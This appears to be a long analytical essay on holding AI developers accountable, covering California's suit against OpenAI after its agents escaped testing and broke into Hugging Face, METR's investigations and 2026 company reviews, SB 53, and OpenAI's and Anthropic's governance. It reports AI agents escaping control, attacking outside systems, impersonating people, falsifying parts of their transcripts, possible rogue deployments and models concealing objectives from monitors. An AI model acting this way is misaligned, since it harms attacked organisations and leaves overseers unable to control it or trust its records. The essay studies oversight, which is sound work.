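California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from OpenAI, and the state has no independent way to check it. It is also hard to interpret without a definition of an incident, because an agent opening a forbidden web page and an attack by 700 agents might each count as one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers, and the nonprofits' complaint refers to thousands under investigation, though these counts probably measure different things.

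The attorney general's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, after opening a formal investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and instead supplied a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".

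OpenAI describes its cooperation quite differently. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The company lists a detailed technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models.

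Both accounts could be largely accurate. A company can choose what to reveal and publish a great deal while withholding what a regulator asks for. Forlini points out, for example, that OpenAI's 37-page technical report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents.

METR's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. If California's allegations are right, METR saw more of the evidence on this incident than the state did, even though METR had no legal powers and the state had a subpoena. OpenAI has a reason to share less with the state, which can use what it receives to seek penalties.

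Under the conditions of METR's access, OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced how they drafted and edited the report, but they stand by its conclusions.

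Even complete records would need careful checking. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and they call that AI "often-unreliable". The agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

### Did OpenAI know more, or did nobody know?

Part of California's case fits Arrow's account of patient and physician. Unlike the public, OpenAI could find out which tests its monitors covered. If the company said it was monitoring tests that it knew it was not, it took advantage of what Arrow called informational inequality.

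But California also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", and its phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether the company understood the warning signs. If OpenAI missed them, neither it nor the public knew that agents were escaping. An expert's promise to use superior knowledge for the buyer's benefit does little for the buyer when the expert lacks that knowledge, whereas Arrow's ideal insurance would work regardless of what the seller knew.

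OpenAI could have known more than the public even if it did not foresee the attack. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its safeguards insufficient. A developer that knows it cannot predict its model's behavior, but tells the public that the model is under control, is concealing how uncertain it is. This extends Arrow's account, but one side still knows something important that the other does not.

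The sightings in May raise a problem that does not arise with Arrow's physician, who is one person. In a large company, one team can know about a danger while the people who approve the tests or write the public statements do not. Developers also decide how hard to look for dangers. In the laboratory experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, sellers spent too little on diagnosis. If the law punished only statements that a developer knew to be false, a developer could reduce its legal risk by monitoring less.

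### The legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the case on the forum LessWrong, the alleged fraud includes misleading statements about safety and deception by the agents themselves, such as impersonating other people. The state also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

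To prove that the statements were fraudulent, California generally has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive. The state could therefore win this part of the case without establishing whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conditions, such as pollution, that interfere with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. California argues that the agents obstructed other people's use of their own computer systems, and that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected device at risk. OpenAI might answer that break-ins at a few organisations are private wrongs. The state also mentions attacks on other targets, including a foreign government's health database, apparently to show a wider danger.

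This claim concerns people who may never have bought anything from OpenAI. Like the neighbours in Arrow's immunisation example, they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer developer or product. California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. According to Vinyas, most of the other states' recent suits, including eight that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, invoke such incidents mainly as they affect ChatGPT users.

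The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group. The liability cap in OpenAI's contracts does not bind the state.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million people who received a misleading statement.

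### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California also has a law written specifically for AI developers' safety statements. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
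|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required; breaking it is a violation | Required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
| False statements | Prohibited, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith | Prohibited |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

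The lawsuit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and Vinyas lists no claim under SB 53. This is somewhat surprising, because SB 53 punishes the breach of a published framework, and the alleged failure to follow the Preparedness Framework resembles such a breach.

The state has not given a reason, but SB 53's terms may explain why it relied on the older law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It therefore covers general statements about safety only if they concern risks on that scale. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would also give OpenAI a defence it lacks under the older law, if the company can show that it honestly misunderstood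 how well its controls worked.

The reporting rules might not have applied to the break-in either. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody has reported any here. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack meets those conditions. Even if it does, the deadline for a report runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer fails to notice.

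### What punishment can deter

A penalty deters false statements only if the state can later show that they were false. Suppose that a false assurance earns a developer an extra $10 million. To punish it, the state needs a failure to come to light, someone to trace the failure to the developer, and enough evidence to prove the statement false. If each step succeeds half the time when the previous ones have, the chance of punishment is one in eight. Let q be that chance, F the penalty and g the gain from the false statement. The penalty deters a developer that cares only about its average profit if

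qF > g

so in this example F must exceed $80 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would have to prove at least 16,000 violations by both defendants to reach that amount. At SB 53's maximum penalty, 80 would be enough. Making the developer give up its profit would not deter it by itself, because it would lose $10 million one time in eight and still gain $8.75 million on average.

The Hugging Face case was unusually easy to detect. The victim, a technology company, noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI then identified itself as the source. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, the gap in monitoring would have been just as large, but outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

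Liability works best for precise statements about a company's own conduct. Records can show whether monitors were running on a particular day. A claim that a model is "acceptably safe" is much harder to disprove, because failures depend partly on luck.

Developers can respond to this risk by monitoring more or by promising less. Hardly anything can disprove a statement that a company takes monitoring seriously, whereas a promise to monitor every test is false if one test goes unmonitored. Even honest developers would have reason to prefer vague statements, because they can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to. Penalties for false safety badges, for example, would not help buyers if safe developers also stopped displaying badges. Buyers should be suspicious of vague statements, but many of the people Jin and colleagues tested were too trusting even when they were told nothing.

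SB 53 limits this retreat, because large developers must publish a framework and justify any material change to it. However, developers largely decide how demanding their framework is, and a modest one is easier to follow. A law could require them to state which tests their monitors cover. The public could then compare developers on specific claims, and the state would have claims it could prove false.

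Punishment may also discourage developers from admitting what went wrong. California's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the company's August account supports several of the state's allegations. Another developer might conclude that OpenAI should have investigated or published less. The state could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than promptly reported incidents, but it would still have to discover the concealment.

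METR has proposed that developers track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators can find out why an agent misbehaved without first proving that anyone lied. But the developer decides whether to give them access, unless the law requires it.

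## METR's 2026 review of four AI companies: what the outside evaluator could check

A few months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR tried a more regular form of inspection. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

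Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes as it works through a problem). Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

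METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept a large one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than testing each model just before its release. METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows one reason why. Some of the dangers METR was looking for could arise while OpenAI was still using the model internally, or if someone stole it. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

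### What METR tested and what it had to accept

The GPT-5 evaluation lasted three weeks. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them significantly about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. METR based these conclusions partly on tests, from which it estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. This was in line with the long-term trend.

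Such results could be worthless if the model deliberately underperformed, so METR used another AI model to search GPT-5's reasoning in 789 test runs for signs of this. It found no clear evidence, but that finding is reassuring only if nobody had trained GPT-5 to make its reasoning look innocent. METR had not watched OpenAI train the model, so it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist" about the facts that METR's conclusions depended on.

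| Question | What METR examined itself | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Its performance on METR's tasks | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance |
| Is it hiding anything? | Its reasoning in 789 runs | Training put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
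| Does other evidence agree? | Whether the results fitted the long-term trend | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results |

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The answers are themselves safety assurances, and more specific than most public ones. If a statement about how OpenAI trained a model is false, the company's records could show it. A statement that the company knows of no contrary evidence is weaker, because it can be true even if the company hasn't looked for any.

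The public saw only a summary. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the published evaluation left out details and specific language from the checklist, though he said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Outsiders therefore could not judge how carefully OpenAI had worded its answers.

A false answer from the developer would probably not have overturned METR's verdict on GPT-5. METR thought that models of that time were far from able to fake the results undetected, and that its conclusions would hold even for a somewhat stronger model. It also expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous capabilities. Without those methods, the developer's answers would matter more as its models improved.

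METR used the checklist again in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. This time it had more ways to check the answers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked follow-up questions, interviewed key employees, read an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. A false answer is harder to maintain when several people must repeat it and internal documents must match it. Again, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

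In the 2026 pilot, METR ran its own benchmarks and open-ended tasks, but it relied on the companies to describe how they used and monitored agents and to report incidents. It also relied on their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could check Anthropic's monitoring more directly because one of its researchers had spent weeks testing it inside the company. METR hoped to arrange similar work at other companies.

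### The terms of the pilot

METR lists the terms that limited its review. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls "a subjective judgment call". Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without notice to the reader.

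METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Because a company could leave the assessment secretly, readers can infer less from a company's absence. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, buyers distrust a silent seller because they know the seller could have spoken. Suppose one company in five has a serious safety problem, and half of those companies would leave an assessment, compared with a tenth of the others. If a company left publicly, readers would put its chance of having a serious problem at about 56 per cent. If it left secretly, they would have no reason to change their estimate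 from 20 per cent. The four companies that METR named stayed, but the public cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to leave can also give a company bargaining power, even if the company never leaves.

METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but customers need such comparisons to choose a developer. Customers can treat the report as a warning about the industry as a whole. Because it doesn't help them tell a careful company from a careless one, it does much less to solve Akerlof's problem.

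No company had the right to approve the public report, which was the main improvement. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them, though it made minor edits in response to their comments. Companies could withhold facts about themselves but could not rewrite METR's assessment of the industry.

Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval, and this practice continued after the pilot. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. It could not measure the model's abilities reliably, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted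 as robust formal oversight".

### A second opinion that the first doctor arranges

Insurers in Arrow's account trust the physician's certificate because they cannot observe the consultation. Readers of METR's report must similarly trust METR because they cannot see the internal models or the companies' confidential answers. But Arrow's physician may earn money by providing the treatment he recommends, whereas METR sells no safety measures and so does not profit directly from saying that a company needs more. METR's donors may value warnings about AI more than reassurance, which could create a bias towards alarm, though a weaker one than the physician's.

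METR's review is closer to the second opinion that Arrow mentions in a footnote. A patient chooses the second physician, attends the examination and hears the result. In METR's pilot, each developer decided whether the review could take place, supplied many of the records and decided which of them the public could see. The public, which relied on METR's opinion, had no say in these terms.

An opinion obtained in this way can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating its own research was low. METR found the argument inadequate and expected Anthropic to revise it.

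### Dependence without a fee

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, according to its account of its funding. However, it uses large amounts of free access to those developers' models for evaluations and other research. For work like the pilot, it also needs access to models and records that customers cannot buy.

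A simple model shows why working without a fee does not remove the dependence. Suppose that an evaluator is deciding whether to publish a finding that a developer would dislike. Let V be the value it places on publishing, A the value of future access, F the value of future fees, and p the extra chance of losing both if it publishes. The evaluator has a reason to drop the finding if

p(A + F) > V

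An evaluator that refuses payment has no fees to lose (F is zero), but it still risks losing access, so the expected loss pA remains. If access is worth ten times as much to the evaluator as the fees would be, refusing them lowers the expected loss from publishing by only about 9 per cent. Refusing payment also removes the incentive to bill for unnecessary work, which the Austrian repair shops had.

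Access to AI companies probably matters a great deal to METR. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and each can see how METR treats the others. METR can test released models without the developer's help, as it has with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, but these tests reveal little about what a company does internally. METR has six levels of confidentiality, which it says it developed to protect its access and the information it receives (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with. This prevents leaks, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who can question the work.

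The model predicts that an evaluator will give up minor findings first, because V is small for them. METR's account fits this prediction. METR says it did not contest every redaction and left out some unflattering claims of little relevance, but it stands by its conclusions. Outsiders cannot easily check whether METR was right about which claims were minor.

A reader commenting on METR's summary was more pessimistic, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems partly right, but the companies need METR too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore relies on evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.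 Those conclusions help Anthropic only if people believe them, so a developer that silenced METR would make METR's later approval worth less. This gives METR some leverage, though it has the least over a developer that expects a bad report.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's funding largely makes it financially independent, but operational independence is harder to achieve while the company controls the systems METR needs to examine. A legal right of access would reduce p, whoever paid for the work.

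METR nevertheless considers the pilot "an excellent step forward". METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, and it had to develop the process with the companies because no template existed. In its June evaluation, METR argued that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without making them public, and it supported trying out the methods before adding the friction of formal oversight. These are good reasons to run a pilot, but they don't make the result a guarantee. METR itself says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

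In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, writes in a personal capacity that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra argues that outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves and recognise an evaluator that was too friendly to the companies.

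### Closer access and heavier redaction in late 2026

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. By early December, its website listed no second report on the four companies, but METR had published a closer examination of Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was responsible for much of the increase.

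METR compared Anthropic's private evidence with the risk report that the company had published in August, and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR could therefore use Anthropic's private evidence to dispute its public account, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from saying so.

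According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This time METR had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

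Anthropic's formal powers were not a good guide to how much it would remove. It had more control over two other METR publications that autumn: a summary of METR's tests on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR's publication in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened, according to METR |
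|---|---|---|
| May: four-company report | Redact its own non-public information | Some supporting details disappeared |
| June: GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the text and block conclusions based on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions or tone |
| September: Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
| October: review of misalignment risks | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
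| November: acceleration at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment used much more company data. This is probably why Anthropic removed nothing from the first and so much from the second. An evaluator with closer access can learn more, but the company then has more to keep secret.

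These redactions matter especially because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. An outside scientist who suspects METR chose the wrong interpretation cannot examine the evidence to test another.

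## Company form and professional duty as grounds for trust: OpenAI and Anthropic

People who cannot examine a developer's evidence may instead judge it by what kind of company it is and whom its staff answer to. Arrow thought patients judged hospitals this way. In 1958 only about 3 per cent of American hospital beds were in profit-making hospitals, 30 per cent were in private nonprofit hospitals, and the rest were in government hospitals. Arrow compared a hospital's services to a hotel's and saw no obvious reason why profit-making hospitals would not provide them more efficiently. Subsidies might explain the pattern by making nonprofit hospitals cheaper, but he also suggested that patients and their physicians distrusted profit: "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations."

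In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave a reason to take the signal seriously. A nonprofit can earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus to the people who control it, so its managers gain less by cutting quality that buyers cannot see. Hansmann expected nonprofits to arise where buyers cannot judge what they get, a problem he called contract failure. He doubted that this explained hospitals well, because a physician can judge the hospital for the patient. The explanation fits nursing homes better, since many residents are frail and have no expert acting for them.

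The evidence roughly matches his expectation. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled studies covering about 38 million American hospital patients and found a 2 per cent higher risk of death in for-profit hospitals than in private nonprofit ones. If 50 patients in 1,000 died at a nonprofit hospital, about 51 would die at a for-profit one. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes in 2009. In 40 studies all the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes, and in three they all favoured for-profit homes. Nonprofit homes had about 11 per cent more or better-qualified staff, and their residents' odds of pressure sores were about 9 per cent lower. These studies did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

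Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can rely on these findings, because both run their businesses as public benefit corporations rather than nonprofits. Public benefit corporations have a stated social purpose but can pay profits to shareholders like any other company.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors a limited profit. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave and Altman returned within a week. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen blame the combination of nonprofit and for-profit for friction on the board, a "management coup" and the departure of safety researchers.

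The directors may also have lacked information. According to Fortune (2026), former board members have testified that Altman misled them. A board that learns about the company from its chief executive can be in much the same position as Arrow's patient.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the group's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. On safety and security questions, the group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can order precautions, including a halt to a model's release, even when the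 company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair attends the group's board meetings but cannot be a director of the group.

The rule about shareholders' interests is much more than a signal. Suppose that delaying a model to fix a safety problem would cost shareholders $4 billion. The directors of an ordinary company would consider that loss, but OpenAI Group's directors must ignore it, including the Foundation's share of about $1 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on charity.

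The weakness is that the directors decide what counts as a safety question. A launch date or a testing budget is both a safety and a commercial matter, and directors who classify it as commercial may consider profit. Outsiders would rarely learn how they classified it. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the Foundation had few directors who could review the group's decisions independently. The committee's power to halt a release would not by itself have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during testing.

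Still, a public official can enforce the conditions, unlike most safety assurances. California's suit over OpenAI's safety statements shows that one of the two attorneys general is willing to take the company to court.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, describes it as "required to balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the wording of the purpose has changed once. The 2021 certificate of incorporation referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

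Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation on its website, says only that Delaware law "permits" directors to balance these interests. The law actually requires directors to balance them, but it protects almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, so they can weigh safety and still decide that profit matters more.

Shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, but customers and accident victims cannot. The share offering made suing much easier for shareholders. At an unlisted company, those who sue must together hold 2 per cent of the shares. At a listed company, they must hold 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Judging by the share counts in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth roughly $28 billion at the offering price. A shareholder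 with about 24,000 shares can now bring a case, though a court would probably defer to the directors.

Anthropic's more distinctive feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single special share that entitles the trustees to elect a majority of the board but gives them no part of the profits. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Kingston, a professor of business ethics. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something is dangerous.

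The trustees do not have final authority either. Before the offering, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust under unpublished terms. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors remove the trustees. As Mowshowitz reads the new filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them.

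The seven founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders left in the company that holds it. The share pays nothing, but Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they still have far more to gain from Anthropic's profits than the trustees do.

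Fried and Reiter would not regard a power to overrule the Trust as a flaw. They say that independent guardians of the mission at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. Trustees whom nobody can remove could make the same mistake. But trustees who can be removed by the people they are supposed to restrain may avoid the disputes in which the public would need them.

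| Feature | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status (both companies) | Directors weigh the mission against profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| OpenAI's safety conditions | Directors ignore profit on safety questions | Two attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | No particular safety measure | The Foundation, by replacing directors |
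| Anthropic's Trust | No particular safety measure | The trustees, unless others overrule them |
| Anthropic founders' share | Nothing about safety | Not applicable |

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November. Of the 980 million shares sold, Anthropic sold about 956 million, for some $79 billion before fees, and existing holders sold the rest.

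Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank about danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

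The law encourages this frankness. A company that sells shares to the public is liable to the buyers if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, even if the company did not intend to deceive. It therefore has a reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, even though it has a reason to reassure customers. A regulator or journalist can compare what it tells each group. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the prospectus, and the liability is to people who lose money on the shares, not to people harmed by the AI.

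Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks the filing also understates the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also says the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If that is right, Anthropic's directors can often argue that both the mission and profits require speed.

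### Costly commitments and cheap ones

Customers cannot use a commitment to distinguish careful developers from careless ones if both can make it equally easily. Public benefit status probably requires little more than some legal work and reports, and it is easy to abandon. Elon Musk's company xAI started as a benefit corporation and dropped the status in 2024.

A costly rule can be more informative. Suppose that public trust is worth $500 million a year to a developer, that developers can accept a binding rule to delay any model with a serious safety problem, and that each delay costs $400 million. A careful developer and a careless one each release four models a year. The careful developer finds a serious problem in a tenth of its releases, so the rule costs it an average of $160 million a year. The careless one has such problems in half of its releases and would lose an average of $800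 million. Only the careful developer gains by accepting the rule, so customers can trust a developer that accepts it.

This works only if somebody finds the problems. If enforcers learn of only half of the careless developer's problems, the rule's cost to that developer falls to $400 million, and it will accept the rule too. OpenAI's safety conditions and Anthropic's Trust both face this difficulty, because the company's own staff do most of the searching for problems.

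Anthropic has kept at least one of its commitments to its own detriment. It refused to allow the American government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers.

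Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than anything in its charter, although it may also have won the company some customers and recruits. But the government knew exactly what Anthropic was refusing, whereas outsiders can't see how well a safety test was done. A company that publicly gives up a contract could still cut a test short without their knowing.

Investors seem not to have expected the commitments to cost them much. Anthropic set the final price above the $70 to $78 range it had given a day earlier and sold more shares than planned. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The final price does not rule this out, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the commitments.

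### Do AI staff have a physician's duty?

The patients in Arrow's account trusted a person as well as an institution. The law and the medical profession back the physician's obligation, but most of that backing is missing for the staff who test AI models.

| | Physician | Safety researcher at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required | None |
| Code of conduct | Puts the patient first | Voluntary, apart from the employer's rules |
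| Discipline | A state board can end the physician's career | The employer can dismiss the researcher |
| Personal liability | Patients can sue for malpractice | Claims normally go to the company |

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a voluntary code. The society tells its members to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and says it may be necessary to blow the whistle if managers do not act. Researchers do not have to join, and a researcher it expelled could keep working. A compulsory code would be hard to write at present because AI researchers do not agree on how much testing is enough, whereas a medical board can compare a physician's conduct with accepted treatment.

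A safety researcher also depends more on one employer than a physician in private practice depends on any one patient. The researcher's salary, unvested shares and future references may all be tied to that employer. A closer medical comparison is a company doctor who examines workers on the employer's behalf.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. California's SB 53 now protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not give the same protection to those who go to a newspaper.

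### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months. In a post on X, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) lists unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate AI's abilities among his worries.

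Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, as he pointed out, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he did not disclose any hidden failure. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

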